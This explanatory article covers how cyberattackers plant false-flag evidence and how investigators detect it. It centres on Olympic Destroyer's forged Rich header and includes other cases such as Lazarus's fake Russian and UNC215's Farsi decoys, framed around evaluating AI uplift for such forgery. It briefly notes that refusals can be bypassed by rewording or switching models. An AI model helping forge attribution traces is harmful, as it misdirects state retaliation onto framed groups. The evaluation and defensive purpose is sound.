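# Testing whether AI models can help disguise a cyberattack as another group's work

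## False flags and how investigators name a culprit

A false flag in a cyberattack is evidence that the attacker plants to make the attack look like the work of a different, usually real, group. The phrase comes from naval warfare, where ships flew another nation's colours to confuse an enemy or shift the blame. The planted evidence may be in the malicious software, the language of its comments, the servers behind it or the hours at which the attackers seem to work. It is meant to mislead attribution, which is the process of working out who carried out a cyberattack, with a stated degree of confidence. The standard example is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics and carried traces pointing towards North Korean hackers. AI models that write code and prose could plausibly make such forgery easier or more convincing. Testing whether they do requires a clear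 idea of what the forger has to get past.

### What attribution is for

How far investigators must trace an attack depends on who needs the answer. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. A company cleaning up its network can often stop at the machine, but a government that wants to respond must know whom to act against. Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, list economic sanctions, criminal indictments, and diplomatic, military or intelligence action among the consequences that states then try to impose. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that governments announce culprits through political, technical, criminal-law and sanctions channels,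 and that their habits varied by country and over time.

A successful false flag shifts those consequences to the framed group, which the planted evidence is meant to implicate, and to any state behind it. There are few plausible candidates to frame. In data that Derian-Toth and colleagues assembled for 2015 to 2020, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were the named sponsors of 75% of publicly attributed state operations. The records are in English and count accusations, not proven guilt, so the figure partly reflects who makes the accusations. That hardly matters to a forger, because investigators already half expect one of these four states to be responsible, and years of public reporting on their hackers give an imitator plenty to copy.

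### From similar intrusions to a named group

Analysts usually begin with intrusions that resemble one another rather than with a suspected country. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, technical attribution depends on close analysis of the available evidence unless a human informant names the culprit. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) write in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* that attribution relies on technical indicators, mistakes, overlaps and luck. Careless operators reuse servers or leave a debug path (a folder address from the programmer's own computer) in the finished program, and researchers use such overlaps to group attacks into clusters.

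The security vendor TrendAI says it starts with a cluster of intrusions, gives it a temporary name, and eventually makes it a named "intrusion set". Its analysts organise the evidence with the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its attacker, capabilities, infrastructure and victim. They also score the evidence so that confidence does not depend on one person's opinion. DomainTools, another security company, treats attribution as a question of how and to what degree rather than yes or no. In both approaches, a group's name stands for a hypothesis that the same attacker is behind certain intrusions. To frame that group, someone has to make a new intrusion look as if it belongs in the cluster.

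Much of the resemblance lies in TTPs, the tactics, techniques and procedures a group habitually uses. A tactic is an immediate aim, such as getting stolen data out of a network. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a procedure is the particular sequence of steps a group follows. ATT&CK, a public catalogue first released in 2015 by the American non-profit MITRE, lists attack techniques and the groups reported to use them. Analysts value TTPs because attackers readily replace their tools and servers but find it harder to change their whole way of operating, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* points out.

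A catalogue that lets defenders compare a new intrusion with a known group's habits also describes those habits to outsiders. But the description is coarse. Many groups share the same techniques, so a match on techniques alone narrows the list of suspects only a little, and the finer detail often stays in private case notes.

### Four kinds of trace

A trace is any feature an attack leaves behind that investigators use for attribution. The most familiar kind is malware, where reused code, compiler settings and recurring programming patterns can tie one attack to another. But different groups' attacks can also share code because groups buy tools, rent attacks as a service and reuse public exploits. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, gives the example of RawDisk, a disk-wiping tool used in both the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.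 Investigators have largely attributed the Aramco attack to Iran, while the United States blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. An analyst who relied on RawDisk alone could be misled even if nobody had planted it to deceive investigators.

Language clues appear in comments, error messages, ransom notes and metadata, the settings that a program or document automatically copies from the computer it was made on. An article from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) explains that metadata can reveal an attacker's native language, user name or even an operation's codename, if the attacker overlooked it rather than planted it. Attackers can easily add a few foreign words, but using them correctly is harder. Native Russian speakers quickly noticed mistakes in the Russian comments that North Korean hackers had written into their malware. Genuine wording can also mislead. Linguists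 who examined the ransom notes from the WannaCry attack concluded that the writers were fluent in Chinese and probably came from southern China, but governments attribute the attack to North Korea.

The physical location of an attack's infrastructure (its servers, domain names and accounts) is nearly useless for identifying the attacker. Attackers break into machines in third countries and launch from there, and North Korean operators have worked from inside China and India. A server's history is more useful. If a known group used the same address in an earlier attack, that link is hard for an outsider to arrange, and registration and payment records may lead to real people. Private investigators can rarely get those records, and often only a state can, if anyone.

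Working hours are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. Logins and file timestamps that cluster in an eight-hour day suggest a time zone, and gaps may match a country's weekends or holidays. But even a genuine pattern is inconclusive, because many countries share a time zone and some people work nights. Timestamps can also be faked. *Threat actors master 'False Flags' tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (IT Security Guru, 2018) lists them first among the items attackers plant. Activity in the victim's own logs is better evidence than a date stored in a file, because the intruder has to keep false hours throughout the operation to fake it.

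In late 2019, fifteen security experts from a forensics course considered five real campaigns and rated how far they would trust different classes of information, from 1 (easily faked) to 5. They judged how much effort and special knowledge a forgery would take, how hard it would be for defenders to discover, how distinctive the trace was, and how closely it was tied to other traces. They then saw one another's scores and could revise their own. Two classes of external infrastructure scored 4.6 and 4.4, and TTPs scored 4.2. Tools scored around the middle, and traces from dark-web forums, where anybody can impersonate anybody, scored near the bottom.

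The ratings are the opinions of fifteen experts who had human attackers in mind, and they do not measure how often forgeries succeed. An AI model might supply the effort and special knowledge a forgery requires, so the ratings may already be out of date.

The experts scored traces one at a time, but a forger's harder problem is making them consistent with one another. Russian comments, activity during Tehran working hours and a server with past links to China do not point to a single suspect. Investigators therefore reconstruct the incident and separately profile known groups, and they start to consider a false flag when the two do not match. This check is useful but not decisive. Real groups change staff, borrow tools and have undisciplined members, so an oddity in the evidence may be a forger's mistake or a group's normal behavior.

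### Evidence that is harder to supply

The choice of victims constrains a forger more than any of this. A group's targets tend to reflect what its sponsors want. A forger that picks victims for its own purposes may not match the framed group's pattern, while attacking that group's usual victims may gain it nothing beyond the deception. Matching the group's motive is difficult for the same reason.

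Attackers can fake either kind of evidence. Some of the fifteen experts thought that comparing an attack's timing with real-world events was a good way to check plausibility, while others thought it gave attackers a great opportunity for a false flag. Interpreting such evidence also takes people who understand politics as well as code. *Cyber Attribution* (2020), a study of false flags based on interviews with British specialists, identified four ways to involve them: mixed teams, political training for technical staff, platforms for sharing information, and outsourcing.

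Governments also hold intelligence that they do not publish. In 2010, the US National Security Agency reportedly broke into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the internet. According to The Cipher Brief, this likely explains how quickly Washington blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. Dutch intelligence reportedly entered the network of a Moscow university where the Russian group known as Cozy Bear worked, and watched the corridor outside the hackers' room through the building's cameras. Such footage can identify hackers even if they plant misleading comments in their malware.

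But such evidence is hard to make public. Derian-Toth and colleagues observe that publishing too little leaves outsiders in doubt, while publishing too much gives away sources and methods. CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, says international law does not oblige states to publish the evidence behind an attribution. So the public often judges a case on the technical evidence, the kind an attacker can most easily doctor.

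Confusion may be all the attacker wants. Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA division chief quoted in The Cipher Brief, says false flags mostly confuse the public and do not fool intelligence services for long. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to check because a false flag that fooled everyone would be recorded as a correct attribution.

### Hiding, inventing and framing

People often use "false flag" for any trick that conceals an attacker, but a test has to distinguish three kinds. An attacker can hide by removing or avoiding traces, hoping that investigators won't be able to name anyone. An attacker can also invent a persona, as Russian operators did with Guccifer 2.0, the supposed lone hacker behind the breach of the US Democratic National Committee. The third kind is framing, where the attacker leads investigators to blame a group that exists.

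In The Cipher Brief, Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment reserves "false flag" for attacks that frame someone else, because retaliation would then fall on whoever the attacker pretends to be. IT Security Guru uses the term more widely, to include attacks made in the name of non-existent groups. Some cases fall between framing a real group and inventing one. The "Cyber Caliphate", which claimed the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, was a fake persona that implicated a real organisation, ISIS.

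Maurer's narrower use is better for testing because hiding works if the investigator names nobody, while framing works fully only if the investigator names the framed group. A test that counted every failure to identify the true attacker as a successful false flag would include many cases in which the evidence was simply thin.

### How investigators state their confidence

American intelligence analysts follow a directive, ICD 203, that separates two scales. One expresses how likely a claim is to be true, in phrases such as "roughly even chance", "likely" and, at the top of the scale, "almost certainly". The other expresses confidence in the basis for that judgement, as low, moderate or high. According to Dark Reading, in the same series on identifying adversaries, analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. An analyst might think a group very likely responsible but have low confidence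 in that judgement because it rests on one source. There is some debate about whether the likelihood phrases, which were designed largely for forecasts, suit events that have already happened.

Companies have borrowed the confidence scale. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence generally means sound argument, consistent high-quality reporting from several sources, in-depth expertise and few gaps in the intelligence. Other firms define the levels differently, and investigators have no universal metric. The levels also do not correspond to court standards such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some states that have taken a public position ask for a "sufficient level of confidence" before an attribution, but that phrase does not specify how much is sufficient.

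Much of what a forger gains may come from lowering investigators' confidence. Evidence that moves an assessment from high confidence to moderate could be enough to stall a sanctions decision, even if the right culprit remains the leading suspect. How far any one trace should move the assessment depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the trace is if the suspected group carried out the attack than if someone else did. A test that recorded only which group investigators named would miss this loss of confidence.

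### What a test of AI assistance measures

"Can an AI model help with a false flag?" combines three questions. Capability is whether the model can produce convincing material if it tries. Compliance is whether it carries out a request instead of refusing, and the compliance rate is the share of requests it carries out. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's result compared with doing the same work without it.

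A model's willingness to help, its ability to do the work, and the benefit it gives an attacker can vary independently. A model may accept every request but produce Russian that no Russian would write, in which case a compliance rate of 100% is little cause for alarm. Another may refuse every time but be able to do the work, so the protection lasts only until somebody finds a different model or a wording that gets past the refusal. A capable, willing model may still add nothing for a person who could have done as well alone.

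Uplift therefore needs a comparison group, which the other two measures do not. In an invented example, twenty people each prepare a case file, the bundle of evidence from one simulated attack, without AI help, and expert graders name the framed group in two of the twenty files. Twenty similar people do the same task with a model, and the graders name the framed group in five. The uplift is fifteen percentage points, though with numbers this small it could easily be luck. If the experimenters had run only the second group, they would have reported a 25% success rate without knowing how much the model contributed.

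The outcome a test measures matters as much as the comparison it makes. A model might halve the time someone needs to write passable comments in a foreign language, which is a kind of uplift. But this would not change the attribution if the graders gave the comments little weight, or if the choice of victims still fitted only the real attacker.

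## The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics

Olympic Destroyer became the standard example of a false flag largely because investigators could prove that somebody had forged one of its traces. In 2020, the United States and Britain both blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack, so researchers can compare what the planted evidence suggested with what governments eventually concluded, and see whom the false evidence misled along the way.

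### The night of the opening ceremony

The opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, began at 8 pm on 9 February 2018. About ten seconds before it started, Sang-jin Oh, who ran the Games' computer systems, saw many messages from his staff on his phone. Malware was wiping the organisers' domain controllers, the servers that decide who may log in to a network. The stadium Wi-Fi, the internet-linked televisions and the official app all failed, and some ticket holders could not get in. Oh's staff rebuilt servers, but the malware wiped them again, and around midnight they took the whole network offline. By about 5 am the South Korean company AhnLab had helped them find a way to recognise the malicious file, and they had everything running again just before 8 am. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who spoke to Oh and wrote a book about the attackers, described the night on the podcast Darknet Diaries.

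The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. It stole passwords on each machine it reached and used them to log in to others. It also ran a wiper, which destroyed files on shared drives for an hour and then left the computer unable to restart. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* traces the worm to at least three starting points: the organisers' network, the French IT contractor Atos, and ski resort hotels. The company's analysts examined a server at one of the hotels, where the worm had shut down ski gates and lifts about two hours before the ceremony. The intruders had been inside that network since 6 February and had worked mostly outside Korean office hours. Kaspersky thought they might have done so to avoid notice or because they lived in another time zone.

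### Rival culprits

The organisers confirmed on 11 February that they had suffered a cyberattack but gave no details, according to Dark Reading's *Cyberattack Aimed to Disrupt Opening of Winter Olympics*. The next day Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the American networking company Cisco, described the malware and named it Olympic Destroyer. It noted similarities to NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive attacks of 2017 that many researchers blamed on Russia. The Daily Beast then reported that the malware had characteristics pointing to Russian forces. Kaspersky compared the programs and found that they cleared logs and deleted backups in similar ways, but it found no copied code. Security blogs had already published the commands involved, so anyone could have used them.

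Intezer, an Israeli company whose software looks for reused code, announced links between Olympic Destroyer and several Chinese groups on the same day that Cisco Talos published its first report. It calculated that the malware shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by one of them, APT3. Talos pointed out that APT3 had built its tool on Mimikatz, a password stealer that anybody can download, so the overlap might mean only that both groups had started from the same program. Intezer's other main finding was harder to dismiss. A function that generated encryption keys had previously been found only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10, and Talos wondered whether the author had left a real clue by mistake.

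North Korea was a suspect because Olympic Destroyer resembled malware used by Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus, the hacking group that investigators associate with the North Korean government. They blame Bluenoroff for the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, and Olympic Destroyer checked for a file with a name much like those of files used in that theft. Its wiper also handled large files in the same distinctive way as Bluenoroff's, overwriting only the beginning. Talos rated the file name a weak clue and the wiping routine a stronger one. But the British company BAE Systems had published descriptions of both in 2016, so an attacker who wanted to frame Lazarus could have used those descriptions to imitate them.

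Some companies declined to name a culprit. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, reported small overlaps between the malware used in the attack and several families of Lazarus malware, but warned that these might themselves be a false flag. Its analysts criticised how people were using code comparison, arguing that if a match on a few functions counts as a link, a casual analyst can build a coherent story about North Korea, China or Russia from the same program. The suspicion of a false flag was therefore public five days after the attack, well before anyone published proof.

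Microsoft's security team mistakenly announced that the worm spread with EternalRomance, a leaked tool for breaking into Windows computers that NotPetya had also used, and withdrew the claim a couple of days later. The malware contained four data layouts from a public demonstration of a related tool, EternalBlue, but never used them. Talos thought the author had probably included them to mislead investigators, though they might also have been left over from an abandoned feature.

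### What the Rich header recorded

On 13 February Kaspersky found what looked like much stronger evidence against North Korea. The wiper's Rich header was identical to the one in a Bluenoroff sample. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), the header matched known Lazarus components perfectly and no other file, clean or malicious, that the company had ever collected. The match seemed to have an enormous likelihood ratio, because it was unremarkable if Lazarus had built the wiper, but only a forgery could easily explain it if anyone else had.

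A Rich header is a small block of data near the start of most Windows programs built with Microsoft's tools. The linker, which joins the separately compiled parts of a program into one file, adds it. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* compares it to a bill of materials. Each entry lists a tool, its version and the number of items it produced. If a programmer writes three C++ files, for instance, the entry for the C++ compiler shows a count of three. Microsoft has never officially documented the header, and many programmers don't know it exists. Because the combination of tools and counts varies between projects, an unusual header can sometimes connect new malware to an older piece.

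The header in the Olympic wiper described a typical program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft programming package from the late 1990s. It listed three C++ source files, some standard library code, and a few items from a 2003 toolkit that gave the program access to newer Windows functions. This list matched the Bluenoroff sample. Igor Soumenkov, a Kaspersky researcher who knew these headers well, checked whether it also matched the wiper.

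The rest of the file came from Visual Studio 2010. One sign was a reference to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Stronger evidence came from the startup code, which a compiler adds to set up the program before the programmer's own code runs. Kaspersky compared many builds and found that only Visual Studio 2010 produces startup code in the form the wiper had.

The header and the program could not both be genuine, because the linker makes its list from the parts it joins. A standard linker would have added at least one entry for the 2010 tools when it attached the 2010 startup code, but the header had none. The header also listed parts from Visual Studio 6 that were not in the program. An old project updated with newer components would not explain these mismatches. Such a project might produce a header with entries from different years, as the Bluenoroff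 sample shows, but the linker would still list every component it used and no others.

Kaspersky's researchers also reconstructed the wiper's source code from the finished program and built it with Visual Studio 2010. The resulting file was nearly the same but had a completely different Rich header. They concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the original wiper's header from Bluenoroff.

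Kaspersky is a Russian company and the West blames Russia for the attack, so some readers will want confirmation of Kaspersky's finding from another source. In October 2018, two Cisco researchers reported the same mismatch between the header and the program in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* (Rascagnères and Mercer, 2018). They attributed the header to Visual Studio 2003 instead of Visual Studio 6, perhaps because it contains entries from both periods. This disagreement does not affect the argument, since they too dated the program itself to Visual Studio 2010.

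### A second copy of the wiper

Another version of the wiper supported the same conclusion. Somebody in France, where Atos has its headquarters, uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. Its Rich header appeared genuine, and it shut down the computer without the hour's delay. According to the timestamp stored in the file, this version was compiled at 10:42 GMT on 9 February, more than an hour and a half after the attack on the hotels and eighteen minutes before the opening ceremony.

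Kaspersky inferred that the attackers wanted quicker results, rebuilt the wiper in a rush, and forgot to forge the header the second time. This explanation fits the evidence but depends on the compilation time, which an attacker can set to anything. Kaspersky added "if true" when it cited the time. The upload shows only that the file existed by that afternoon. If the compilation time is false, the file could be an earlier build, made before the attackers added the forged header.

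The copied header contradicts the program it is in, which proves the forgery whichever account of the second file's history is right. The second file adds an example of nearly the same program with a header that seems to belong to it.

### What the forgery left open

Kaspersky published its analysis on 8 March 2018 and presented it at its own conference in Cancun. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018) quotes Soumenkov telling the audience, "We have 100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group." The header alone cannot justify that much confidence. It proves that somebody copied a Bluenoroff header into the wiper, but Bluenoroff's own developers could have done that as easily as anyone. They might have hoped that investigators would discover the forgery and clear them.

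Kaspersky considered this double bluff and thought it very unlikely. Lazarus would have had to guess how skilled the investigators were, since analysts who found the matching header but failed to prove it false would have blamed Lazarus for its own attack. Lazarus also had no apparent motive. Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony, so embarrassing the hosts would have made little sense for North Korea.

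The attackers' methods also differed from those of Lazarus. Lazarus had protected some of its malware with passwords of more than thirty characters, which it never stored inside the program. Olympic Destroyer used a similar kind of protection, but its password was "123" and was stored in its own code. The worm had to carry the password because it ran without anyone there to type one in, but this meant the protection did very little. Kaspersky's researchers thought an experienced group was unlikely to have designed it that way. These are good reasons to exclude Lazarus, and they don't depend on the evidence from the header.

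Investigators could learn even less from the forgery about who the real author was. Kaspersky found that the attackers had used NordVPN, which hides a user's internet address, and the hosting company MonoVM. Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as Fancy Bear, had used both before. But the link is weak because both companies sell to the public and accept bitcoin. Kaspersky asked whether somebody might be trying to frame Sofacy in turn. Vitaly Kamluk, who led its Asia Pacific research team, told Dark Reading that his team had not attributed the attack to Sofacy. A day after the technical report, Kaspersky still described the attribution as an open question.

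### How the blame reached Russia

By 25 February 2018, unnamed American intelligence officials had blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in comments to the Washington Post, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reports the officials' claims that the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers in early February and had used North Korean internet addresses and other tactics to make the intrusion look like North Korea's work. If they were right, the false flag extended to infrastructure as well as malware. Security experts said it was unclear whether this access had caused the failures at the ceremony.

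Nobody outside government could check any of this, as Schneier (2018) complained on 1 March in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*. He also doubted the motive given in the press reports, revenge for the punishment of Russian athletes over doping. He thought an attacker who blamed North Korea was more likely to want trouble between the two Koreas and the United States, but added that he didn't know. Kaspersky dismissed stories based on anonymous sources as rumour. The press account matched the official position two years later, but in March 2018 a careful reader had little reason to prefer it to the others.

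Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American security company FireEye, later found evidence linking the attack to Russia that did not depend on the wiper. According to Greenberg on Darknet Diaries, Matonis started with the infected Word documents that the attackers had emailed to Olympic targets from November 2017. He found similar documents, made with the same publicly available tool and aimed at Ukrainian companies, government agencies and LGBT activists. He then looked up the web domains that the documents contacted and the addresses where those domains had been hosted. After a few more steps, he recognised a domain from an FBI warning about the hackers who had broken into American state election systems in 2016.

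This infrastructure history did not depend on the Rich header or on any resemblance between programs, so the deception in the malware did not affect it. However, each step in the chain could be a coincidence, because anyone could have used the document tool and unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an internet address. The choice of Ukrainian targets strengthens the evidence, since neither North Korea nor China had an obvious reason to pursue them.

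On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which security companies call Sandworm, and American officials announced the charges four days later. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice accuses two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya, but says that the defendants are innocent until proven guilty. Moscow has repeatedly denied involvement, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

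Some details of the indictment match evidence that Kaspersky had published more than two years earlier. The US Department of Justice alleges that on 28 December 2017 one of the officers sent an infected document in an email that appeared to come from South Korea's National Counterterrorism Center. Kaspersky had described an email with the same supposed sender that somebody in South Korea uploaded for scanning on 29 December. The two may well be the same email, which would support the prosecutors' account of the attack, but their claim that a GRU officer wrote it must rest on other evidence.

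According to the indictment, the Russian officers designed their campaign in response to the International Olympic Committee's decision of 5 December 2017, which stopped Russians from competing under their flag. But revenge for that decision cannot explain the earliest work on the attack, which began before it. The officers' preparations started in early November, according to the same document, and Kaspersky found that the attackers had bought one of their servers on 10 October. Russian officials could easily have seen a ban coming, because the doping investigations had been running since 2015.

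Britain accused the GRU on 19 October, the day the Americans announced their charges. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) reported that the GRU had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had "high confidence" that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. The 95% figure comes from the British scale for expressing probability, and readers cannot work it out from the published evidence. MITRE's *Olympic Destroyer* (2019), an entry in its ATT&CK catalogue, now also attributes the malware to Sandworm.

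### What the deception achieved

The forged header's clearest effect was that Kaspersky's similarity software returned a perfect match with Lazarus. Few other products could have made the same mistake. Rascagnères and Mercer note that code-comparison tools generally ignore the Rich header and compare only the code that follows it. The forger had carefully faked a trace that most investigators would never have checked, and Kaspersky knew of no earlier case in which anyone had used this evidence for attribution.

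Kaspersky gave differing accounts of how far the header fooled its own analysts. In its technical report, it said that the overlap had seemed too good to be true and had "felt like a false flag from the beginning". In the next day's announcement, however, it said that the matching header and other similarities had led its researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. Some of the team may have been suspicious while others were convinced. In either case, they checked the header by hand because other evidence did not fit Lazarus, including what they had found at the hotel.

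The public proof of forgery came 23 days after the discovery of the overlap, but Kaspersky's paying customers learned of the forgery sooner, through a private report in February. Kaspersky did not publicly accuse Lazarus in the meantime, so the researchers who found the forged header did not publish a false attribution based on it. Dark Reading reported that several experts had initially blamed North Korea, and Kamluk said the attackers had "fooled a lot of smart people", but neither named the people who were misled.

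The cruder resemblances had more effect in public, leading within days to announcements about Chinese groups and headlines about Russia. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware*, which reported on Kaspersky's March presentation, repeated Microsoft's claim that the worm spread with EternalRomance even though Microsoft had already retracted it. Yet the attackers may not have planted all these resemblances. They could have used code from Mimikatz simply because it is useful, and the similarities to NotPetya now look like genuine traces of the same authors. The copied Rich header is the only trace that has been publicly proved to be a forgery.

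Kamluk believed that the attackers had wanted researchers to find the malware, since the wiper did not erase its own components. His colleagues noticed that the attackers had done much less damage than their access allowed, and suggested that the attack might have been a test of how researchers respond to false flags. The UK government, however, judged that the aim was almost certainly sabotage, and credited the Games' administrators with preventing worse disruption. The attackers may have wanted both to sabotage the ceremony and to shift the blame to someone else, and the available evidence does not show which mattered more to them.

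If the false flag was meant to make governments blame North Korea, it failed. American officials were privately naming the GRU within about two weeks of the attack. Neither the United States nor Britain made a formal public accusation for thirty-two months, but the British record offers little evidence that the false flag added to the delay. Britain took eight months to blame the same unit for NotPetya, a year for BadRabbit, and more than four years for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, so the Olympic delay could have been just as long without a false flag.

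## Other recorded false flags, and attackers' use of AI

Many of the other public cases come from *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*, which Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade wrote while working at Kaspersky and submitted in February 2016. According to Kaspersky's introduction to the paper, *Wave your false flags!* on Securelist, researchers had discussed such deception in private, but nobody had yet substantiated it in public. The paper is a good catalogue but incomplete as evidence, because Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade held back technical details for legal and commercial reasons and asked readers to treat the supposed nationality of each group as rumour. BAE Systems, the American security company Mandiant, and the British and American governments published later cases with more of the evidence.

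### Words in the wrong language

In December 2014, the security company Blue Coat exposed a group called Cloud Atlas. The BlackBerry version of the group's malware contained Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen", and the Android version contained Hindi characters. An early bait document had a Spanish title and came from a Spanish speaker's computer, and the attackers' internet addresses were mostly in South Korea. Investigators found ordinary explanations for the Spanish and Korean clues. The attackers had probably stolen the document from an adviser at the Spanish embassy in Moscow, and the Korean addresses belonged to home routers they had broken into.

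These clues contradicted one another, so they did not frame anyone in particular. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade thought the attackers were most likely trying to confuse investigators, but accepted that the text might have come with code borrowed from several places. Cloud Atlas mainly attacked Russian government and diplomatic targets, used nearly the same bait documents as an older group called Red October, and compressed data in almost the same way. Kaspersky publicly linked the two groups in the same month as Blue Coat's report, so the confusion did not last long.

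Lazarus, the North Korean group that Olympic Destroyer's creators later tried to frame, made a more focused attempt at a false flag in its attacks on banks. Security Affairs reports that BAE Systems analyzed about half a dozen samples and found that the malware used Russian words, spelled in Latin letters, to communicate with the attackers' server. SC Magazine's *Malware targeting banks contains apparent false flags designed to frame Russians* reports that the Russian had wrong verb tenses and other awkward mistakes that suggested an online translator. The Washington Times (2017) quotes BAE's researchers as saying that some of the translations had changed the meaning entirely. They concluded that the malware's creators were not native Russian speakers and that the Russian was probably a decoy.

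BAE published this in February 2017. The Russian security company Group-IB later dated the start of the impersonation to March 2016, about eleven months earlier. C4ISRNET's *New report details 'clear attribution' of Lazarus Group hacks* quotes Group-IB as saying that the disguise initially misled some researchers who had analysed the code quickly. Group-IB did not name them or say how long they were misled.

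The translation errors show only that no fluent Russian speaker wrote those words, so the case against Lazarus needed other evidence. Symantec, another American security company, found malware at a Polish customer containing text that matched earlier Lazarus programs. It also found the group's file-wiping tool at a customer in Poland. Not everyone was convinced, and Kaspersky Lab's *Lazarus Under the Hood* describes a search for stronger connections.

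Some of the Russian traces may not have been planted. Group-IB counted among them a commercial product, written by a Russian programmer, that protects software from analysis, and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that Russian-speaking hackers had created. Any hacker might use these because they work, and if Lazarus obtained exploits from Russian speakers, some of the Russian could have come with them. One command, "podgotovkaskotiny" (roughly "preparation of livestock"), is grammatical, and a Russian programmer could have chosen it as a joke, though CyberScoop, which printed it, took such wording as a sign that the developer did not know Russian. Jake Williams, the founder of the security company Rendition InfoSec, told CyberScoop that he would guess the false flag was intentional, because North Korean hackers had repeatedly blamed others for their attacks.

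It is similarly unclear whether the Chinese words in a late 2017 campaign against South Korean cryptocurrency users were a false flag. Recorded Future's *North Korea Targeted South Korean Cryptocurrency Users and Exchange* attributes the campaign to North Korea. It notes that two of the words, "yima" for decoding and "yaoshi" for a key, suited the functions they named, but a third, "yinzi", did not. The company thought the misuse might signal a false flag, but it also considered obscure technical slang, a Chinese supplier who had sold the exploit, and a developer who knew some Chinese. There is too little text to choose reliably among these explanations.

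In the third case, the attackers framed Iran. Mandiant (2021) described how a Chinese espionage group it calls UNC215 had broken into Israeli government bodies, IT providers and telecommunications companies from January 2019. The attackers left Farsi text and file paths containing "/Iran/". On at least three occasions they also used a tool that was associated with Iranian hackers but whose source code had leaked. According to VOA (2021), the initial evidence pointed directly to Iran, but investigators changed their minds after looking more closely and comparing the intrusions with other espionage in the Middle East.

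Language also helped the analysts here. Israel Defense's *Cyberattacks attributed to Chinese intelligence target Israeli security organizations* quotes Mandiant's judgement that the Farsi terms in an attack in Kazakhstan looked "auto translated", because native speakers do not commonly use them. The attackers had also reused code, servers and digital certificates, and relied on two custom programs that Mandiant knew from Chinese espionage. Mandiant published its findings in August 2021, more than two and a half years after the Israeli intrusions began. It did not say when its analysts ruled out Iran as the attacker, so the deception could have fooled them for at most that long, and probably for much less time.

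Mandiant wrote only that the Farsi "may have been intended to mislead" analysts, and this caution seems right. Its list of related malware includes samples with suspected targets in Iran, and Iran's government had accused APT27, a Chinese group with similar targets, of attacking its networks in 2019. A group that spies on Iran has reason to keep a folder named after the country and to translate text into Farsi, and traces of that work could have ended up in attacks elsewhere. The leaked Iranian tool makes deliberate deception more likely, since it has no obvious connection with spying on Iran, but the attackers may have used it simply because it was free.

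### Other people's malware and signatures

An attacker can plant a rival's name or program without knowing a foreign language. The developers of Duqu 2.0, spyware that Kaspersky found in its own network in 2015, put the words "ugly.gorilla" in one component. Ugly Gorilla was the online name of Wang Dong, a Chinese army officer and member of the hacking group APT1, whom an American grand jury had indicted in 2014. Another version of the component contained "romanian.antihacker".

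Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade called the idea that APT1 was responsible "patently ridiculous". Parts of the new program had the same structure as the original Duqu of 2011, so APT1 would have needed the original's source code. The planted name therefore never fooled Kaspersky, but the two suggest it might have fooled a less experienced team that only searched the web for odd text. The developers may have put the names in this component because it was a driver file stored on disk, where responders were more likely to find it than the rest of the spyware, which stayed in memory.

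In a 2015 campaign against Peruvian institutions, which Kaspersky calls TigerMilk, the attackers signed their malware with a certificate stolen from the hardware company Realtek. Software companies use such certificates to sign their programs so that a computer can check where a program came from. The makers of Stuxnet had used the same certificate. Stuxnet is the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and many people attribute it to the United States and Israel. The certificate had expired in June 2010, so it could no longer help a program pass security checks. Kaspersky's researchers could imagine no use for it except to make investigators blame the Stuxnet team.

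The rest of TigerMilk made that hard to believe. It relied on a common exploit and noticeably destabilised the computers it infected, which is not how Stuxnet's makers worked. But the attackers needed that certificate's secret key to sign new programs, and Kaspersky could not explain how they got it. When the paper appeared, Kaspersky had rejected the framed group as the culprit but had not identified the real attackers.

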